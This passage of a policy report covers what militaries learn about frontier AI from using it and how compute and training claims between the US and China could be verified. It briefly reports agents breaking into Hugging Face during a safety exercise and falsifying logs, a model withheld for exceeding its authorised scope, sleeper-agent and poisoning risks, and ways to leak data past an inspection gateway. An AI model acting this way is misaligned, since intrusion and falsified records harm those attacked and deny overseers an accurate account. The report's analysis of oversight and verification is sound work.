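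A test from the same month isolates the effect better because the model stayed the same. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark it runs that consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans have solved. The foundation used two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, tracks its progress and carries out the actions it chooses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare different companies' models on equal terms. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in view as it works.

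An official who had seen only the lower score would have wrongly thought that much of the test was beyond Astra, although evidence to the contrary existed on the same day. Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness is the fairer way to rank Astra against a competitor's model, while the higher score is closer to what Astra can do when people who know it well set it up. A government worried about what a model might do in a crisis needs the higher score.

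Military users may fall short of what a model can do by more or less than 37 points, depending on the task. Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 depends on keeping track of a long series of moves, so software that manages context probably helps more there than it would with summarising a report. Users cannot work out the size of the gap on their own tasks by using the model more often in the same way.

Successes in the field are better evidence of a model's abilities than failures are. If an Army agent finds an intruder on a network, the underlying model can help to find intruders, but if the agent misses one, the cause could be the model, poor instructions, missing data or a safeguard that blocked the request. OpenAI says it does not give the department "guardrails off" models, so some refusals that military users meet will reflect the company's rules and not the limits of its technology.

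Specialists have trouble finding those limits too. METR, a research group, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR did not treat its time-horizon figures as robust. If the people who design these tests cannot produce a figure they trust, a defence ministry is unlikely to get one from ordinary use.

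### Models the military does not have

Even if the Pentagon could elicit the full capabilities of every model on its networks, it would know only about the models that developers had given it.

Some of the delay between a model and its military version is administrative. The Pentagon announced its plan to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil about two months after the portal opened, and ChatGPT arrived more than six months later. OpenAI could have switched to a newer model during the wait, so the version that arrived was not necessarily six months old. But a developer keeps training models while a customer works through approvals and contracts, and a customer who looks only at the portal would not see that training.

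A developer can also decide not to release a model. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore had a model that ran well enough to test and was newer than the one its ordinary customers were using. A rival state would want to know about such a model, perhaps more urgently because of why OpenAI held it back.

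On 6 October 2026, OpenAI revealed another internal model by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts the model had written, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI acknowledged that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026). OpenAI also chose what to publish, so the collection shows what the model achieved but not how often it failed.

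OpenAI chose to publish those papers independently of any military deployment, and mathematicians in Beijing could read them on the same day as officials in Washington. Readers learned more about OpenAI's internal model from the papers than they could have by watching a million people use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

It is not known whether OpenAI told the Pentagon about either model by another route, such as a risk forecast provided for in its contract, a test before release or an informal conversation. The National Security Agency reportedly had early access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. Even with such access, an agency cannot tell from using one model whether the developer has a better one.

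### What a security authorisation examines

When American officials authorise a cloud service for classified work, they are mainly asking whether it can protect the military's information. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider draws a boundary around the service. Inside it are the buildings, machines, software, accounts and network connections that will store or process military information.
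2. It documents how it protects everything inside the boundary. The requirements come largely from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and cover matters such as encryption, passwords, software updates and guards on the door. Classified work brings stricter rules, including security clearances for staff.
3. Assessors compare the documents with the real system, try to break in and list the weaknesses they find.
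4. DISA officials decide whether to grant a provisional authorisation.
5. The military office that wants the service decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
6. After approval, the provider keeps reporting new weaknesses, incidents and major changes.

The Pentagon learns a lot from this about the machines that run a model on its networks. Michael said in June that secret and top-secret work runs on a specialised cloud that only the department can use. The copy of a model's weights on that cloud is inside the boundary, so the same locks, guards and access rules protect it.

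A provider normally leaves the developer's training cluster outside the security boundary of a classified service, because the cluster holds no military information when a company trains a general-purpose model. The developer's master copy of the weights is normally outside for the same reason. An official could therefore approve an excellent classified service without knowing how well the developer guards the original weights, and a thief would presumably target whichever copy was easier to steal.

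The government's security requirements also cover suppliers, however, so an assessor might ask how a developer tracks changes to its software and prevents tampering with the files it delivers. The answers could reveal something about how the company works, though the developer would not need to count its chips to answer a question about tampering. The boundary could also expand if a developer adjusted a model using classified data, because the machines it used would hold military secrets and need authorisation themselves. Officials might then learn a good deal about the adjustment, but it would normally take far less computation than the original training run.

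An approved cloud can also host a model with hidden faults. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned in 2025 that an adversary could poison the public data from which a commercial model learns. Someone could also plant a "sleeper agent", a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger occurs. Encryption and guards don't protect against either. She added that if a company used military data to adjust a model, outsiders might be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.

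These dangers give the Pentagon its own reason to ask about training. In the same article, Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, raised a similar worry, asking what would follow if China had been able to access the data that trained the model. To answer him, a developer would have to explain where its data came from and who could change it. It would not have to disclose the size or timing of the training run, which would be more useful to a rival state.

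### Who holds the logs

Every time someone uses a model, the software around it can record what happened. On a typical cloud service, different parts of the system produce different records:

| Record | Where it usually originates | What an official could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins and times of requests | The portal or application | How many people use the model, and when |
| Text of requests and answers | The application, the model service or both | What staff use it for and where it goes wrong |
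| Safeguard decisions | The developer's filters | Which requests the filters flagged or blocked |
| Load on the machines | The cloud host | How much computing power military use takes |

Even a complete set of these records would show inference on one network and nothing about training elsewhere. The records are still the best evidence of how the military uses AI, so it matters who keeps them.

OpenAI says it will check that the military respects the agreed limits on using its classified service. To do this, it would need at least the results from its classifiers, the programs that judge whether a request or an answer is acceptable, and probably some of the text that led to those results. OpenAI does not say where it stores these records, how long it keeps them or whether the Pentagon gets a full copy.

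The records most likely stay on the classified network, where OpenAI's cleared staff read them. Classified text can't simply be sent to the company's ordinary offices, and OpenAI says that cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop". The government would then control where the records are stored, and OpenAI would control the software that wrote some of them. This is an inference from how closed networks operate, and the redacted "System Oversight" section of the contract might confirm or refute it.

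The Pentagon would have good reason to guard these logs closely, even from its suppliers. Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security business, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk. An AI system has access to separate files on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments, and someone asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer could be more sensitive than any of the files. Lee's employer sells security products, but the example is sound. A log of such answers would list the military's weak points, and no government would give that to a rival to build confidence about AI.

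### When Palantir stands in between

Claude reached the military's classified systems through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Palantir acts here as an integrator, building other companies' models into a larger product.

An integrator changes what each party can see. When an analyst asks Maven a question, Palantir's software can add documents, maps and instructions before it sends the request to a model, and the answer comes back through the same software. Palantir is therefore in a good position to record who asked and what they were working on. The model's developer may receive a request with no name attached and little sign of its purpose. The cloud host may see only that some machines are busy. How much data each company keeps depends on contracts and settings that are not public.

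This may be part of why Anthropic's chief executive could not say whether Claude had played a role in a particular airstrike, although secrecy rules might explain it just as well. There is similar uncertainty about the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claims that an Anthropic executive raised concerns about Claude's use in the raid, and Anthropic denies it. If the claim is true, someone at the company learned of the use afterwards, but it is unclear from the disputed accounts whether they learned of it from a log, Palantir or the news.

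The integrator also affects what the Pentagon learns about performance. When Maven users say they prefer ChatGPT, they are judging it together with the instructions, search tools and data that Palantir supplies. A model could do badly on Maven because Palantir designed the instructions for a competing model. Officials could check by running the same tasks on the model directly, but they would need Palantir and the model's developer to cooperate.

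On the other hand, an integrator can make it easier to change suppliers. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Anthropic months earlier, while about 90 per cent of the department's classified systems overall had done so. The department can compare several models inside one familiar product, but it also becomes more dependent on Palantir for the records of how each model performed.

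### Shanahan's question about the weights

In the summer of 2025, soon after the first four contracts, Shanahan told DefenseScoop he would have liked to know whether the companies had given the Pentagon their raw model weights. He said that would be "a big deal" because the government could do far more with the weights than with access to the model alone.

He was right about the difference, because with the weights and enough chips, the Pentagon's own experts could test a model for months without the company watching. They could try different harnesses, retrain the model to stop it refusing requests and look for hidden behaviour. The government could then handle much of the elicitation problem itself. The experts could also see the model's size, one of the facts an outsider needs to estimate its training compute.

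An Anthropic official answered him, "On model weights, we do not share our model weights." OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions about the contracts. OpenAI's later cloud-only arrangement suggests that the company has not given the government its weights to use freely.

A company can refuse to share its weights and still have a copy on a military network, as Anthropic must have had while Maven used Claude. Anthropic's refusal presumably meant that customers could send requests to the model but had no right to open or copy the files. The Pentagon can guard the building that holds a model's weights without being allowed to examine them. If a developer did hand over the weights, officials could study that model thoroughly but would learn nothing from the files about a successor already in training.

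## What a rival state would need to know about compute, training and capability

Officials in Beijing might fear that an American developer is about to gain a sudden lead, that the Pentagon will let AI make dangerous military decisions, that a developer will lose control of its own systems, or that someone will steal a model's weights. Officials in Washington might have the same fears about China. They would need different facts to assess each fear, and a defence ministry that buys and runs frontier models learns a lot about some of those facts and almost nothing about others.

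### What each fear would require

A state that fears a rival will suddenly pull ahead needs facts about a developer's training compute, current training runs and internal models. It would also want to know how many chips the developer has, because that number limits how soon another run can start. These facts go out of date quickly. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for the past decade. At that rate, a typical figure from a year ago would be a quarter of today's.

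Compute figures alone would not settle this fear. Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of compute, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such progress among the main difficulties in checking an agreement. A rival that knew only the compute could therefore be surprised by a developer with better methods. The latest test scores would not be enough either, because the next model could still surprise it.

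The fear of dangerous military uses is mostly about who makes decisions. A rival would ask which decisions the software can make, who has to approve them and what happens when communications fail. Training compute hardly matters here, since a small, cheap model could do terrible damage if it could launch missiles without approval. The rules may also differ from what officers do under pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless their governments clearly define which decisions people must make. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

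To assess the risk of losing control of AI, a rival needs to know how models behave inside the company developing them and to hear quickly when something goes wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether the United States was attacking China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

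Theft of model weights is the most awkward subject to discuss with a rival, because the state asking may itself be a likely thief. To judge the risk, it would need to know where every copy of the weights is and how well the developer guards it. The UN board describes a broader "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even a facility's location or computing capacity can reveal sensitive information. The developer's government could more safely share an inspector's overall verdict or promise to report a theft, though it might be slow to admit that a developer's best model had been stolen.

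### The four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job of checking another state's AI development into four goals. Their study is a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, and it draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It deals with computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, so it covers frontier training but leaves out most smaller projects. An inspector would try to confirm that:

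1. Developers trained the models they have declared, and produced the declared outputs, in the way they claim.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the required properties, such as a particular result on a safety test.
3. The operators of known AI data centres have accounted for how they used them.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

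Suppose the United States declares that a developer trained one model at a data centre in Texas. An inspector could check how much compute the run used and test the model, and find both as declared. But the developer could have used the same machines for a second, undeclared run, so the inspector would also have to account for the rest of the data centre's time. There might also be an undeclared data centre in Ohio, so someone would have to look for other sites too.

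When the Pentagon tests a model, it does something close to the second of these jobs, though it chooses tests that matter to a military customer. Neither its reported contracts nor its security approvals require it to do the other three.

Scher and Thiergart's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, uses three example goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and making sure that a test of a model is authentic. These overlap with much of the above but differ in two useful ways.

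To find hidden computing, Scher and Thiergart would mainly follow chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. They reason that developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one run between several sites. Several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could then replace one large one, and each would be easier to overlook. Chips are easier to follow because they come from a narrow supply chain.

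The other difference is what the two states have agreed. Scher and Thiergart's example is a limit on training, and an inspector tries to show that no run has exceeded it. Baker and colleagues' framework can also confirm the details of a run that the rules allow. This second use is closer to the present situation, because American and Chinese developers are both training large models and a rival mostly wants to know how large they are.

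The UN board's broader list of what states could verify includes computing capacity, the location of AI systems, the data used in training, whether systems follow declared procedures and whether a particular sector, such as the military, is using them. The board also describes an early-warning arrangement in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company providing the computing would check for this notice before letting the developer use the machines.

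Under this arrangement, a government would get the information months earlier than it normally does as a customer. A rival state would benefit only if the notice went to an international body or the host government passed it on. The board considers the scheme technically feasible but does not address the political difficulties.

Even perfect answers to these questions would leave some fears unresolved. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector might prove a model stayed under a limit on operations without showing that the limit makes anyone safer. Both their study and Scher and Thiergart's focus on checking agreements, but the United States and China have not agreed to limit training. Until they do, the goals are best treated as questions that a worried government would ask.

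### Adding up the computing

The hypothetical training run described earlier shows how precise the answers would need to be. Each of its 100,000 chips is roughly as fast as Nvidia's H200. The H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips together perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

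If the operator can explain nine-tenths of that compute, about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP remains unexplained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, so the operator could hide a training run of that size in the unexplained tenth.

The operator could create the gap by leaving 10,000 chips out of its records for the whole 90 days, or all the chips for nine days. It could also report every chip and every day correctly but claim to have achieved 36 per cent of peak speed when the true figure was 40. An inspector who counted the machines and watched the doors would miss the false speed figure. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable share of peak speed among the problems researchers still have to solve.

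A gap would not prove that anyone had cheated. Chips break, training runs crash, and engineers do not always keep good records of small experiments. An honest operator could easily struggle to explain a tenth of its computing, and a suspicious rival would have trouble telling that operator from a dishonest one.

How much the gap matters depends on what the rival fears. A new model trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would be unlikely to lead the field in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the whole hypothetical cluster could perform in 90 days. A rival worried only about a sudden leap in capability might therefore accept that a tenth of the compute at one data centre is unexplained.

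A rival state would have more reason to worry if gaps at several clusters added up. Four such clusters that each left a tenth of their computing unexplained for a year would together leave about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount estimated for training Grok 4. The developer would need distributed training to combine this computing into one run, which would be difficult to do efficiently. It would be simpler to train an existing model further, for instance to make it better at breaking into computer networks. That can take far less compute than building a model from scratch, so a state worried about a particular dangerous skill would need much more complete accounts of how the computing was used.

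### Why usage says little about training

By June 2026 the Pentagon had counted "tens of millions" of prompts on GenAI.mil. A rough calculation shows how little computing that might involve. Assume that:

- Staff sent 30 million prompts.
- Each prompt and its answer came to 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.
- The model had 200 billion active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token.
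- It performed 2 operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb for inference.

The Pentagon has not published the figures needed to check the middle two assumptions, and the portal now offers several models. On these assumptions, the model processed 60 billion tokens, which took about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1/20,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The hypothetical cluster could do that much computation in about ten minutes at 40 per cent of its peak speed, though inference would probably take longer because it usually uses chips less efficiently.

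Changing the assumptions makes a large difference to the total:

| Assumptions | Total inference | Share of Grok 4's estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million prompts, 2,000 tokens each, 200 billion active parameters | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | About 1/20,000 |
| The same, but 20,000 tokens each because staff attach long documents | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | About 1/2,000 |
| 100 million prompts, 20,000 tokens each, 1 trillion active parameters | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1/125 |

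Military use could also grow until inference compute is no longer tiny compared with training compute. If each of the department's 3.5 million people had agents that processed a million tokens every working day for a year, running a model with 200 billion active parameters would take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 70 per cent of the estimate for training Grok 4.

The total number of prompts would show how much work military staff had given to the models, but not whether the developer was training a model ten times larger that year or had stopped training altogether.

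A rival state could learn only a little about the model's training compute or capability from its size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token of training data. A model with 200 billion active parameters would therefore need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 100 trillion. If the two versions had the same design, they would answer at the same speed on the same chips, even though one had used five times as much training compute. The version with more training would probably give better answers, but better training data might also improve them.

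Usage records can still help an inspector check a data centre that handles both training and customers' requests. To work out how much training took place, the inspector has to subtract the compute used for inference, which an operator could exaggerate to hide a training run. Records from a classified military network would not help much with this because the developer normally does its general training on other machines.

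### Where defence contracts help

The table compares what a rival would want to know with what the home government can learn from using the models and from the American contracts described so far. It excludes intelligence gathering and other laws, through which the government may learn much more.

| What a rival needs to know | What contracts and military use supply | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute: the operations used in recent and current runs | No known duty to report it, and usage records cover inference | Poor |
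| Training runs: which ones are under way and when they will finish | Forecasts about near-term models, with the detail left largely to the developer | Partial |
| Internal capability: what the developer's best model can do | Tests of supplied models, briefings and sometimes early access | Partial |
| Data-centre stock: how many chips the developer can use and where they are | An inventory of machines inside the approved military service | Poor |
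| Weight security: how well the developer guards every copy | A detailed review of the copy on the military network | Partial |
| Military uses: which decisions involve AI and who approves them | Usage records, operating rules and the military's own staff | Good |

The information in the rows marked "partial" is useful. Officials can learn from a forecast that a model is coming even if they know nothing about its chips, and a rival would be better informed if the home government shared that forecast.

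The two sets of questions overlap most on military use. The Pentagon does not need a developer to tell it which officers approve a strike or which staff use a model to help plan one, because those people work for the Pentagon. It may have to get some records from Palantir or a cloud company, but it already has the most important facts. A rival is also bound to care about these facts, because they could affect a crisis next week, whereas a training run may not produce a usable model for months.

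US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's report of the interview, he also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The reported agreement is vague and, according to VOA, did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, an AI system might choose hundreds of targets.

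Xi had already reached a narrower understanding with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The one Bessent described would cover many more operations and so be much harder to check. A rival might be able to learn how a country authorises a nuclear launch, but it could hardly monitor every officer who receives a list of targets from a computer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

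The Pentagon could describe which operations need human approval, the rank of the person who gives it and the procedure when a system fails, all without handing over its logs. China could publish the same details. Each side would learn something about how the other expects to behave, and their officers could discuss cases the rules do not cover. But neither would know whether an officer had checked a recommendation before approving it. A military can also change its software or its rules soon after describing them.

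### What Washington could learn about China

The American evidence comes from contracts with companies that mostly keep their weights private. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. What would Washington gain from learning that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had begun using one of these models to plan operations?

Washington would learn little about how capable the public version was, because American experts could already have downloaded and tested it without asking the developer or the PLA. Beijing would find it harder to assess the capability of a closed American model deployed by the Pentagon, because it would have to depend much more on the access the company provides.

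Washington would still learn something about the PLA from the news. Liao told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If Washington knew which units had adopted a model and whether they used it for supply planning or targeting, it could judge how far that effort had gone. The downloaded weights do not contain this information.

The PLA might also have changed the model, for example by training it further on classified documents, connecting it to sensors or giving it tools that the public version lacks. Tests of the downloaded copy would then be a useful starting point but could miss what the military version does best. American analysts would face the same elicitation problem as any other tester, and they would also be unable to see the software around the model.

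Analysts also could not work out from the weights how much compute the developer had used. They would know the model's size, but they would also need to know how much data it was trained on and how many failed runs came before it. The developer might publish those figures, but Washington would have to decide whether to believe them. Analysts also could not tell from the weights whether the developer had kept a better model for itself or for the Chinese government. The PLA could also choose an American open-weight model, which would tell analysts nothing about progress at Chinese developers.

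Washington can also learn about Chinese compute from chip sales. American companies supply some of the chips and need licences to sell them, so US officials can track legal sales much more closely than they can track a model inside the PLA. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 and that China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". He was defending the administration's export policy, so his estimate deserves some caution. If Chinese manufacturers do catch up, American sales records will become a poorer guide to the compute Chinese developers have.

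A count of chips inside China would also miss training done abroad. The Associated Press reports in WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* that Chinese companies had trained their models on computing capacity rented at Southeast Asian data centres with advanced American chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such remote access. The new rules may reduce the practice or encourage companies to hide it better.

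Training abroad complicates the UN board's idea of notifying a host government before training begins. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, for example, it is unclear whether the Chinese or the Malaysian government should receive the notice. Either government might have an incomplete picture unless the company also reported its training elsewhere. The board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on location.

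China and the United States therefore know different things about each other's AI. The United States can examine open-weight Chinese models in detail and knows something about chip sales to their developers. China can read about American companies in their announcements and in the press, but it cannot download the models that OpenAI keeps private. Both would have trouble learning about an unannounced training run, and watching how the other's soldiers used AI would not solve that.

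### What the US-China dialogue has covered

Chinese and American officials began discussing AI in a new bilateral dialogue in September 2026, which has so far concentrated on emergencies. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system that would let each country flag AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

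The negotiators left export controls on chips out of that discussion. This made agreement easier, because the controls are one of the most bitter disputes between the two countries. It also removed an obvious way to start talking about compute, since chips are the part of AI development that outsiders can count most easily.

China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials therefore had a larger role than one might expect in talks about military risk. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side.

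When Xi visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue.

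The two governments left most of the channel's details for later. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. An investment manager quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count. If theft counted, the channel could help with one of the rival's four fears, but only after the theft had happened.

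Chinese commentary after the summit suggested a more detailed agenda. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected negotiators to work on common grades of risk and rules for reporting incidents. Its article, published by 华尔街见闻 as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, said the rules should settle how quickly a state must report, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't. That would be considerably stronger than an ordinary hotline, which a government can decline to answer. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice. Neither government has announced an agreement on these possible topics.

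American suggestions have been about risks too. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to people outside governments. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This comes closer to what a rival wants to know about capability. If Chinese officials learned how American testers measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, they could interpret American test results better. But they would still need the results, which a discussion of methods does not oblige anyone to share.

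Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The meeting also produced the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described. Preparations for another round of the dialogue had begun before they met, and officials set the round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan.

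The topics reported for these talks leave out most of what a rival would need to judge an AI race, including the compute used in current training runs, advance notice of new runs and a count of each country's data centres. Some of these may have come up in private, but discussing them would be a large step for governments still arguing over chip sales. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

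A channel for incidents could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and it might help officials get used to sharing technical information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, even though the results of the September summit may be about as much as the relationship allows. He notes that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to guard information about their progress.

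Even the hotline depends on what companies tell their governments. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and probably appoint technical staff to handle the reports. Without domestic reporting, an American official who took a call from Beijing about a runaway agent might have to call the developer before answering.

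## What technical tests show about proving compute and training claims

If a government wants to tell a rival state about a developer's training, it first needs evidence from the developer, and a contract can only require evidence that the developer can produce. Developers already keep records that would help their home government check a compute figure. Convincing a rival state is much harder, because many of the methods for doing so have only been proposed, simulated or tested on a single chip.

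### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without showing it to the inspector. Their design relies on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The process would run as follows:

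1. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through a gateway device. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header where someone could hide a message, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less hidden information.
2. The device computes a hash for each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
3. The developer keeps the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
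4. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the developer sends the matching requests and answers to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that it gets the same hash, without showing the inspector the data.

The inspector can check a small sample. If a developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

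American and Chinese officials would struggle to agree on a single chip that both trusted, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw that later tests miss. The design avoids this problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. The inspector relies on the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter in the optical cable gives the developer a copy of everything that processor sends, so the developer can confirm that only hashes go out. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that replace the header fields, so neither can choose them to carry a message. The inspector must still confirm that no other cable or radio link leaves the building, which the design leaves to physical monitoring.

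Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the device in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about 320 gigabits per second in the worst case, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other engineers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, so the speed problem can probably be solved. It is less clear whether the complete device would withstand an attack by specialists, and the designers want experts to test this.

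The published costs are also estimates. Storing a year of that traffic would take about 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives, which the designers put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. They chose pessimistic assumptions, such as a cluster that answers customers at full capacity all year, but the figure leaves out the secure facility that would re-run the work. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

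Even a perfect version of the device would support some claims much better than others:

| Developer's claim | Could the traffic record support it? |
|---|---|
| This answer left the cluster on this date, and nobody has altered the record since | Yes |
| This model produced this answer from this request | Yes, if the secure facility can reproduce the answer |
| The cluster did no undeclared work | Only if the re-run work accounts for nearly all the machines' time |
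| The training run used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No, because most of the run's traffic stays inside the cluster |
| The model passed a safety test | No, someone still has to test the model |
| The developer has no hidden data centre | No, the design leaves this problem out |

The record is therefore weakest on training, which a rival worried about a race most wants to know about. During training, chips mainly exchange data with one another. The gateway would record the training data going in and perhaps the finished model coming out, but a developer could train an undeclared model and keep it inside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device aims to stop the results of hidden work from leaving and does not directly prevent the work itself. They plan to describe taps for the internal network later.

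Some results could still get out because chips do not always produce exactly the same answer twice. The inspector has to tolerate small differences, and data could be hidden in them. In the designers' worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for that purpose in April 2026.

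### Re-running part of a training run

Partial re-running tests training claims more directly. The developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between copies. An inspector picks a few of these intervals at random, loads the earlier copy onto trusted chips, repeats the training steps and checks whether the result is close to the later copy. If the checks succeed, the inspector can estimate the compute for the whole run by multiplying the operations in each step by the number of steps.

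If the developer of the hypothetical 90-day run on 100,000 chips saved a copy of the model every hour, the run would be divided into 2,160 segments. An inspector who repeated 20 of them would redo less than 1 per cent of the work. If a tenth of the segments were false, 20 random checks would include at least one false segment about 88 per cent of the time. But a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need about 100 hours to repeat each segment, so the inspection would take nearly three months. Saving a copy every ten minutes would cut this to about two weeks, but would require storing six times as many copies.

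The inspector must also recognise a false segment when one comes up. An honest re-run may not match exactly because of small rounding differences, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fabricate results that pass a simple comparison. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch this, but the problem remains unsolved. Even a perfect re-run would confirm only the run that the developer declared.

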